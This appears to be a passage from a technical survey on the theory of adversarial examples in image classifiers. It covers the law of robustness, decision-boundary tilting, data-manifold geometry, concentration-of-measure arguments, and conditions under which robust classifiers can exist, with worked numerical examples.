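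They also showed that the bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart. A model can therefore store all n points and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and fit every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 by placing a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each point xᵢ. But a new random point almost always falls outside every bump, where the output is zero, so the model does not generalize to new inputs even though it has enough parameters and a small Lipschitz constant.

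### Noise, isoperimetry and bounded weights

Without label noise, the class might contain a smooth function that fits every label, in which case no lower bound could hold. Some noise is realistic, and Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. But the theorem applies only to models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that it does not apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level, and that early stopping had already helped in experiments on adversarial training.

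The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was trained on 300 million synthetic images, so nd is nearly a trillion, hundreds of times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt network. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network may not fit the noise in its labels and the images may not satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions. But the raw product nd is a poor guide to how large a robust network has to be.

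Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data, for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and for some curved surfaces, where the surface's dimension replaces d. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Nobody has established that natural images satisfy isoperimetry.

Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption. For any data in a bounded region, they proved a lower bound of order √(n/p), which is smaller than the original by a factor of √d. In the CIFAR-10 example, the new bound is about 0.07, too small to rule out anything of interest. The law's strength in that example therefore comes almost entirely from isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may be enough to fit general data robustly, but their weaker bound only allows for this and does not prove it.

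They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. Intuitively, points in a bounded region get closer together as their number grows, and a model that fits conflicting labels on nearby points must be steep. For 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004. The bound becomes large only when the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension.

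The limit on parameter size is the least troubling premise in practice. The proof requires it because a single parameter of unlimited size could encode a list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke used this principle, with a very peculiar activation function, to build a three-layer network that violates the law. In the single-author preprint *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) argues that two-layer ReLU networks obey the law up to a logarithmic factor even with unlimited weights. Shmalo's proof counts functions instead of weight settings. Each ReLU unit creates a kink in the function, and kinks along different hyperplanes can't cancel, so a function with Lipschitz constant L can't have a kink larger than about 2L.

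### Smoothness is not the same as robust accuracy

The global Lipschitz constant is the model's steepest slope anywhere, including regions that contain no images. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit noisy data with an extremely small average squared slope, so the steepness their theorem requires may be confined to tiny regions. If those regions surround a few mislabelled training images, they could barely affect accuracy on attacked test images. The theorem also uses ℓ2 distance and training error, whereas the usual benchmark uses ℓ∞ distance and test images.

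*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) raises another difficulty, which is that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten without moving the decision boundary. The paper replaces the constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under isoperimetry, if a classifier's training error is below the lowest true error rate in its hypothesis class by a fixed amount, its class stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)). Such a classifier therefore again needs about nd parameters to keep the boundary a fixed distance away on average.

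This is closer to what matters to an attacker, since a few steep spots no longer determine the result. But the proof covers only finite collections of classifiers, such as networks whose weights take a limited set of values. For continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues bound the average of the margin divided by the global Lipschitz constant. That ratio is the guaranteed radius, and the true distance to the boundary can be larger.

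*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) tried to connect the law to error on new data under attack. Suppose the label noise has variance 0.25, a model's mean squared training error is 0.04, and no allowed perturbation can change its output by more than 0.1. Its training error under attack is then at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09, but its error on new data is at least 0.25, so smoothness keeps error under attack low only on the training set. This gap is largely ordinary overfitting, because no model can predict the noise in new labels even without an attack.

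More and colleagues used this gap to derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For the whole class of smooth functions, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For functions with small error under attack, the bound also depends on the perturbation size. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, and they ran no experiments, so how network size affects robust accuracy on new data remains unsettled.

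### Do larger networks help?

Under the law's premises, a large model is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. A model with more than nd parameters can still be as steep as any other. Bombari and colleagues (2023), cited by von Berg and colleagues, proved that enough parameters produce a smooth fit in one regression model trained in the lazy regime. They also showed that this result does not hold for random features models, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the output layer learns. Even the positive result may not carry over to classifiers, because Wang and colleagues proved that a single gradient step can fool lazily trained networks.

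Larger networks are generally more robust in experiments. Bubeck and Sellke examined Madry and colleagues' adversarial training on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If MNIST images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke suggested that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, 10 to 1,000 times more than robustly trained networks had at the time. They called the comparison highly speculative. Their figure assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but they also cite an estimate of about 40. Using 40 gives roughly 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached.

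Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all to at least 99% training accuracy. Inputs were farther from the decision boundary on average in wider networks, although increases in this distance levelled off. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to good classifiers.

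The LipNeXt results suggest that larger models help mainly when there is enough training data. Without synthetic images, increasing the model from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline in certified accuracy to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images, increasing the model from 256 million to 512 million parameters improved every accuracy figure.

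In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived an exact formula for the error of adversarially trained random features models under attack, in the limit where n, d and p grow in proportion. In this setting, a large excess of parameters can worsen performance under attack. This is compatible with the law of robustness, because the models are large enough to overfit but p stays far below the roughly nd parameters that the law requires for a smooth fit to noisy labels.

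Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) gave a more pessimistic estimate in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They argued that a modest excess of parameters is enough for robustness on the training set, but that robustness on new data can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. This is a worst-case result and may not apply to natural images.

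## Decision boundaries and the data manifold

Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images. A 32 × 32 grid of random colour values, for example, almost never looks like a photograph. Researchers therefore often assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Test accuracy depends only on how a classifier behaves near that surface. Several explanations of adversarial examples concern the space around it, where a decision boundary can be badly placed without causing any test errors.

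### Moving along the manifold or away from it

An on-manifold perturbation moves an image along the surface, so the result is another natural image, such as the same cat with its head turned. An off-manifold perturbation moves the image at right angles to the surface, away from natural images of every class, including the class that the network switches to. Such a perturbation therefore doesn't justify a change in the network's output.

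Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, checked how close two datasets come to lying in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of the 784 do. The remaining 5% still matters at the scale of adversarial perturbations. If each colour value has a standard deviation of about 0.25, the part of a typical CIFAR-10 image outside those 216 directions has an ℓ2 length of about 3, while the largest benchmark perturbation has a length of 1.74. Results that assume a flat subspace therefore apply only roughly to photographs.

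### Boundary tilting

The tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin proposed is easiest to picture in two dimensions. Suppose every input is a pair (x, y), but all the data lie on the horizontal line y = 0, with one class at x = −1 and the other at x = 1. A linear classifier computes the score

x·cos θ + y·sin θ

and picks the class by its sign. At θ = 0 the boundary is the vertical line x = 0, at distance 1 from both classes. Raising θ leans the boundary towards the horizontal. Since y is zero for all the data, the score keeps the sign of x, and the classifier makes no errors at any angle below 90°.

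The distance from each class to the boundary, however, is cos θ, which is only 0.017 at 89°. At that angle the boundary runs almost parallel to the data, just below one class and just above the other. The shortest adversarial perturbation moves a point by 0.017 vertically and 0.0003 horizontally, so it is almost entirely off-manifold. In the plane, random noise would often push a point across this boundary too, but in thousands of dimensions it almost never points in the direction of the tilt.

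Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting a boundary changes some predictions. For Gaussian data, Tanay and Griffin showed that a tilt from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the predicted class for a share

(arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)) / π

of the data, where r is the standard deviation across the line divided by the standard deviation along it. With r = 0.001, tilting from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the predictions, yet it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

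A decision boundary can tilt with little loss of accuracy, and Tanay and Griffin attributed such tilting to overfitting. They trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and measured the angle between the weight vector and the difference of the two class averages. The angle was about 4° under the strongest penalty on large weights and about 83° under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. With weaker penalties than that, the classifiers fitted the training images almost perfectly, did worse on new ones, and relied more on directions in which the images barely vary.

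Tanay and Griffin also returned to their artificial task, in which the right half of each image is black or white, and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With a weight penalty, the classifier stayed within 3° of the ideal direction. Without one, it fitted every noise image and tilted by about 87°, and barely visible static could then fool it. The perturbations resembled those that fool deep networks on photographs, although this classifier was linear. They suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting.

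It is doubtful that penalising large weights would prevent such tilting in a deep network. When every pixel was rescaled to the same variance before training, the most accurate penalty setting gave a test error of only 1.2% but left the classifier tilted by about 86°. The penalty prevented tilting only when the classifier worked on the original pixel values, which the later layers of a deep network don't receive. Tilting is also a hard way to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images, because if a tilt merely fits noise in the training images, the two networks should tilt in unrelated ways.

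*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient, which is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, would then lie along the data manifold and might therefore be easier for people to interpret.

### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Tanay and Griffin's classifiers never tilted along directions in which the data did not vary at all, because those directions can't help fit the data. Neural networks can still tilt along them after training because they start from random weights.

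Melamed and colleagues analysed this for a two-layer network with m hidden units,

N(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + u_m·ReLU(w_m·x).

The weights wᵢ start as Gaussian values with variance 1/d, where d is the input dimension. The output weights uᵢ are fixed at ±1/√m, and the sign of N(x) gives the class. All the data lie in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, where ℓ is the codimension of the data and the number of off-manifold directions.

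Each step of gradient descent changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs. Every training input lies in P, so the sum does too, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P never changes from its random starting value. That part doesn't affect the output for any input in P, so it can't be detected from training or test examples. But it does affect how the output changes when an attacker moves an input out of P.

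If k of the m units are active at an input in P, the off-manifold part of the gradient has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For CIFAR-10, suppose the 216 directions held all the variance, so that ℓ = 2,856, and half the units were active. The bound would then be 0.48. At that slope, a step of length 2 changes the output by about 1, while an input whose entries have size 1 has a length of 55. Melamed and colleagues also argue that the outputs for the hardest training points stay small, because the loss has almost no gradient left once the network classifies them with some confidence.

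A large gradient alone does not guarantee an adversarial example, so a second theorem constructs one. It perturbs the input along an off-manifold direction built from the starting weights. This raises the input to every unit that opposes the current prediction and does not raise the input to any unit that supports it. The same direction works for every input in P, and only its sign and length change, so the theorem gives a possible cause of universal perturbations. Like the theorems on random networks, it doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

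The proof of the second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). At d = 3,072, this allows no more than eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and the gradient bound holds without it.

The mechanism suggests two remedies: starting with smaller weights and penalising large ones. If the initial weights have standard deviation 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the off-manifold gradient is at most 1/√d, and changing the output by 1 requires a perturbation about as long as the input. Penalising large weights multiplies their off-manifold part by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. The training examples do not increase this part again. With ηλ = 0.00005 and d = 3,072, reaching the same bound takes about 87,000 training steps.

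Melamed and colleagues tested whether smaller starting weights made three-layer networks more robust, using MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. With smaller weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks that left the subspace needed larger perturbations. Attacks confined to the subspace needed perturbations of about the same size as before, so the change did little to reduce on-manifold vulnerability.

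### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Other researchers have looked for the cause off the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) focuses on codimension. Salvatore and colleagues group this paper with others that argue a network behaves well on the manifold but becomes brittle outside it, where it was trained on no examples.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) tested this on synthetic and realistic data. According to Melamed and colleagues, the experiments showed a decision boundary that stays close to the data manifold, so very small changes perpendicular to the manifold cross it. Such a boundary has to dip to one side of the images in one class and to the other side of the rest, which fits the name "dimpled". The subspace theorem supports part of this picture by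 proving that a boundary can pass close to the data off the manifold. But it covers only flat manifolds, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved ones as an open problem.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) tested the off-manifold account in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* and, according to Salvatore and colleagues, found adversarial examples on the manifold as well. These examples are harder to identify because moving far enough along the manifold can turn a real 3 into a real 7. An on-manifold change is adversarial only if the original label still fits.

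The result shows that some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, so projecting inputs back onto it cannot be a complete defence. It does not show how many of the examples that ordinary attacks find are off-manifold. An unrestricted attack takes the shortest route to the boundary, and if the boundary is tilted or lies close to the data, that route will mostly leave the manifold.

### How much of image space a class fills

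Salvatore and colleagues (2026) study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. As samples they use the noise images mentioned earlier, which they adjust by following the gradient until the network passes that confidence. They then compute the participation ratio

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

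where the λs are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single direction, and D if they vary equally along all of them.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for photographs of one class. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the ratio for a standard network was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Results were similar for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The set of images that CLIP matched to a string of gibberish had as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

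Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples originate in these high dimensions, because a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image. They illustrate the idea with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

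(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance still left in the other d directions, where the point is about √(d/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid reaches out to about R.

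In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension for the same radii, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The simulated value of 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the largest benchmark perturbation. The model therefore reproduces the trend, but high dimension alone does not make its distances as small as those in real networks.

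The sampling method makes the figure of 3,060 hard to interpret. A million images of purely random pixels would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a standard network becomes confident after tiny changes to such an image, the samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly the same ratio. A robust network needs larger changes, so its samples move further from the noise and can share more structure. The ratio may therefore mostly reflect how far the sampler had to move, which is itself nearly a measure of robustness. Salvatore and colleagues also found that random images were further from the lower-dimensional sets, but they measured that distance along the same optimisation, so it isn't independent evidence.

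The word "dimension" is also ambiguous here. If a network is 91% confident that an image shows a cat, a small enough change in any direction leaves it above 90%. In the strict geometric sense, the set of images it labels "cat" with over 90% confidence therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The set of images that people see as cats does too, since they still see a cat after someone adds faint noise to a photograph of one. The comparison with photographs compares everything a network accepts as a cat with actual cat pictures, which are a much smaller set than everything people would accept.

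The correlation across the 18 networks doesn't show whether a lower participation ratio causes robustness either. Adversarial training could raise robustness in some other way and lower the ratio as a side effect. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, barely below that of the standard network, although its ratio for dogs had fallen to 1,397. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks to have a low ratio. Training a network to have one without using adversarial examples, and then attacking it, would test the causal claim much better.

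### Fifty directions from each image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, started from photographs instead of noise. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. They compared standard networks with networks of the same design trained adversarially at an ℓ2 size of 0.5. The table shows percentage accuracy when the attacker may use only the first or only the tenth direction.

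| ℓ2 length of the change | Standard, first direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25 | 95.25 | 90.83 | 90.83 |
| 0.1 | 51.43 | 83.82 | 86.29 | 90.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.91 | 10.48 | 79.93 | 90.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.33 | 73.57 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.72 | 17.26 |

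For the standard network, the decision boundary was nearly as close along the tenth direction as along the first. The perturbations were hard to see even along the fiftieth, whereas those for the adversarially trained network became noticeable at around the twentieth. Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions and found that the boundary was usually close along those too. This is further evidence that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions.

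Curvature was measured on 50 of the images, using ten directions for each and networks with a smooth activation in place of the ReLU. The boundaries curved more strongly in adversarial directions than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries and moved them further from the images. It affected both curvature and distance far more than the choice of architecture did.

The number of directions is also relevant to boundary tilting. A step perpendicular to the shortest path to a flat boundary never reaches that boundary. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine of the perpendicular directions, but Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image. A tilted plane can therefore only approximate a network's boundary locally, because the boundary must bend around the image to be close in so many directions.

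Their result fits the idea that much of the vulnerability lies off the manifold. If photographs of a class vary in only about 20 independent ways, as the neighbour-distance estimate suggests, at most 20 perpendicular directions can run along the manifold. At least 60% of the combined squared length of the 50 directions must then point off it. This also holds for the adversarially trained networks, so adversarial training pushes off-manifold adversarial examples further away without eliminating them.

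## Concentration of measure and the claim of inevitability

Several theorists have argued that no training method could eliminate adversarial examples, because in a high-dimensional space almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny. If a classifier gets even a small fraction of inputs wrong, nearly every input would then be close to one it misclassifies. The argument applies however the classifier works, but it relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed, and those assumptions are open to doubt.

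### Why a small error set is close to almost everything

Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let μ be its probability. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε succeeds from every point within ε of E. Mathematicians call this larger set the ε-expansion of E. An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest probability that the expansion can have for a given μ. A distribution shows concentration of measure if this smallest value is close to 1 even when ε is small. (Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness uses the same property to bound network size.)

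Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) use the Gaussian version in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. If the error set has probability μ = Φ(a), its expansion, the set of points within distance ε of it, has probability at least Φ(a + ε). Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. A half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) meets this bound exactly, so no error set of probability μ has a less probable expansion.

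Suppose the inputs have 3,072 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier errs on the 1% of inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33. Half of all inputs have a positive first coordinate, so shifting them by at most 2.33 makes the classifier err. A shift of 4.65 is enough for 99% of inputs. A typical input has length √3,072, or about 55, so these shifts are only 4% and 8% of its length. The shifts would be the same size in one dimension, where a typical input has length about 1, so extra dimensions make them relatively small by making the inputs longer.

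### Concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests the argument on a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by running projected gradient descent along the inner sphere, so that every perturbed point kept its true class. The nearest error was 0.18 away on average, whereas two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart. These adversarial examples lie exactly on the data manifold, so off-manifold directions can't explain them.

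Of all error sets with a given probability on a unit sphere, a cap around a pole is the furthest from points on the sphere on average. But most of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near the equator, and even a small cap extends almost that far. In n dimensions, the average distance to a cap of probability μ is about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For n = 500, this distance is 0.10 when μ is 1% and 0.23 when μ is one in ten million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles it.

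Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure a network's error rate, the distance from typical points to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible at that rate.

The theorem does not constrain a classifier with no errors, and one of the three designs produced such a classifier. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with one coefficient per dimension. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range and no adversarial examples remained. With a million training points, most of the coefficients were wrong, yet the estimated error rate was no higher than about 10⁻¹¹, because the mistakes cancel out on a typical point. An attacker can pick directions in which the mistakes don't cancel out. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another classifier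 for the spheres that is nearly perfect even under attack, using a modest amount of data. It uses the fact that random points on a sphere of radius r are almost all about r√2 apart.

### Other data, and other meanings of "inevitable"

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the result from spheres to every concentrated distribution in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) restate the theorem in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* using h(μ, ε), the smallest probability that a set of probability at least μ can have after it is expanded by ε. Any classifier with error rate μ has an error rate of at least h(μ, ε) under attack. Dohmatob (2018) built on this theorem to study the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence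 and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that both results apply only to classifiers that already make errors.

Other theorems cover perfect classifiers too, but they define an adversarial example differently. In the results above, the classifier must misclassify the perturbed input according to that input's own true label, whereas in the next two the prediction only has to change. The definitions nearly coincide for tiny changes to photographs, which almost never alter the true label. In the theorems, though, the change may move an input into another class, and then the new prediction can be correct.

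Fawzi and colleagues assume that a generative model g turns d independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and that g has Lipschitz constant L. If no predicted class covers more than half of the images, a share of at least

1 − √(π/2)·e^(−ε²/(2L²))

has another image from the same model within ε that gets a different prediction. At ε = 2L the share is 83%. With images scaled to a typical length of about √d, a perturbation of 2L is relatively small whenever L is far below √d.

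The theorem would also apply to a person sorting the images. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generative model with very many dimensions. Since people mostly resist them, we may learn more from the theorem about images than about why networks fail.

Its numerical predictions are also far from the robustness measured in networks. Using a generative model with d = 100 for CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that every classifier must be vulnerable, on a quarter of the images, to perturbations no longer than 10% of the image's length. The figure was 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The bound therefore does not rule out a classifier 50 times more robust than the adversarially trained network.

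They also proved that if two classifiers rarely disagree, then for most images some small perturbation changes both predictions. This could explain transfer without assuming anything about how the models were trained. But it shows only that such a perturbation exists, not that one computed from a single model will fool the other, as happens in transfer experiments.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues assume instead that inputs lie in the unit cube and that the probability density of a class never exceeds some limit U. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues derive the following form of the bound from the proof. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then at least

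1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

of that class is either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an input with a different prediction. For ε = 1.74, the ℓ2 length of the largest benchmark perturbation on CIFAR-10, and a class that fills the cube evenly (U = 1), the share is over 99.999%.

The bound becomes useless once U exceeds about 150,000. In 3,072 dimensions, even a class that evenly fills a cube with sides of 0.996 exceeds this, with a density of 1/0.996^3,072, or about 220,000. Such a class is hardly any safer than one that fills the whole unit cube, but the theorem no longer proves that it is vulnerable. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also objects that concentration arguments rely on most points of a high-dimensional region lying near its boundary. If natural images all sit near the centre of their region, that fact doesn't explain why they are vulnerable.

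*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives a limit from the overlap between classes. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a share m of each can be paired one-to-one with inputs of the other class that are at most 2ε away. An attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can move both members of a pair to their midpoint, where the classifier has to give them the same label and is wrong about one. The error rate under attack is therefore at least m/2. Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to match one distribution to another, gives the largest possible m.

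If no cat picture is within 2ε of a dog picture, this limit is zero. Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the limit on real datasets but, as Mahloujifar and colleagues point out, didn't establish how an estimate from a finite sample relates to the true value. A sample may contain few close pairs even when the underlying classes overlap.

The table sets out what each result makes unavoidable.

| Assumption about the data | Does it cover a perfect classifier? | What is unavoidable |
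|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a sphere | No | A small average distance to the nearest misclassified point |
| Any concentrated distribution | No | An error rate under attack of at least h(μ, ε) |
| Smooth function of many Gaussian numbers | Yes | A nearby input with a different, possibly correct, prediction for most inputs |
| Bounded density in the unit cube | Yes | For most of a class, an error or a nearby change of prediction |
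| Two classes that come within 2ε of each other | Yes | An error rate under attack of at least half the share that can be paired |

### Errors in random noise

A variant of the argument needs no assumption about natural images. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of one image produces noisy copies that follow a Gaussian distribution, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to them. If the classifier errs on 1% of the copies, at least half of them are within 2.33σ of an error. If the decision boundary is also flat near the image, the original image is exactly 2.33σ from the boundary. In that case, with σ = 0.1 and 3,072 values, the noise has a length of about 5.5, while the shortest adversarial perturbation has a length of 0.23.

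Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state their conclusion in their title, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. A year earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had noted that leading image models make errors when the noise is strong enough to see. The argument explains the gap between random and adversarial perturbations, because a classifier that rarely fails in noise can still have a decision boundary very close to the original image. It doesn't explain why networks fail in noise that people can see through. The predicted distance from the original image to the boundary is also approximate, because real boundaries curve and can be nearer or further away than a flat one.

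Testing with noise can't confirm robustness to perturbations of the size used in benchmarks either. If the decision boundary were flat and 1.74 from the image, the error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 would be about 10⁻⁶⁷, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

### Are natural images spread out enough?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. One reason is that real images aren't uniformly distributed on a sphere and may lie near a structured, low-dimensional manifold.

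Suppose the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent Gaussians with standard deviation 0.25. By the isoperimetric inequality, a classifier with 92.7% clean accuracy could then have at most about 41% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10, one of the certified networks described earlier, has the same clean accuracy but a certified accuracy of 55.8% at that radius. The images must therefore be less spread out than the Gaussian model assumes.

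Gilmer and colleagues made a similar check on MNIST and found a half-space that contains 1% of the digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network erred on 0.7% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The half-space shows that the data does not force errors to be that close.

Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a more systematic test. They searched for the error set that is best for a defender, which contains a required share of the images and has as few other images as possible within ε of it. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered dense clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then measured the share of test images in this set and the share either in it or within ε of it.

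On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set containing 5.94% of the test images whose expansion at ε = 8/255 contained 18.13%. They also looked for a set at least as large as the share of clean images that Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassifies. Its expansion contained 29.21% of the images, whereas the network misclassified 52.96% under attack. The gap was much smaller on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the expansion contained 8.28% and the network misclassified 10.70% under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers.

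Newer networks are closer to the estimate. The top network on RobustBench fails on about 26% of CIFAR-10 images under attack, 8 points more than the 18.13% that Mahloujifar and colleagues found for a similar clean error rate. But a better search might find an error set that expands less, so concentration could force fewer errors than the estimate. It is also unknown whether any learning algorithm could produce a classifier with such an error set.

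Concentration explains almost none of the vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error set containing 5.14% of the images that grew to only 5.83% when expanded to include every image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.49. Perturbations of about that length reduced the accuracy of Paiton and colleagues' standard network to zero.

### Small volume and separated classes

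Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, they call a class "concentrated" if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of tiny volume. This is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such data "localized".

Pal and colleagues scale n-dimensional inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. They prove that if some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under attacks of size ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·e^(−nε). Here C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. The set is this small because an input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region, and trimming a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume.

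This condition is weaker than it sounds, because Pal and colleagues also assume that no perturbation takes an input outside the ball. All the data must therefore already lie within a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, which occupies a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of the full ball's volume. That fraction is below e^(−nε), so the theorem adds little beyond the constant C, and localized data can still be hard to classify robustly.

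Their sufficient condition is more informative because it also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has all but a share δ of its probability in its own set, and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then a classifier exists whose error rate under attack is at most δ + γ. This classifier assigns to each class all points within ε of that class's set, except where these regions overlap.

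In one example, the first class clusters around a single point of a sphere and the second is spread evenly over the rest. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the bound from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* is vacuous. A flat boundary separates the classes robustly, and high dimension helps because nearly all of the second class lies near the equator, far from that point.

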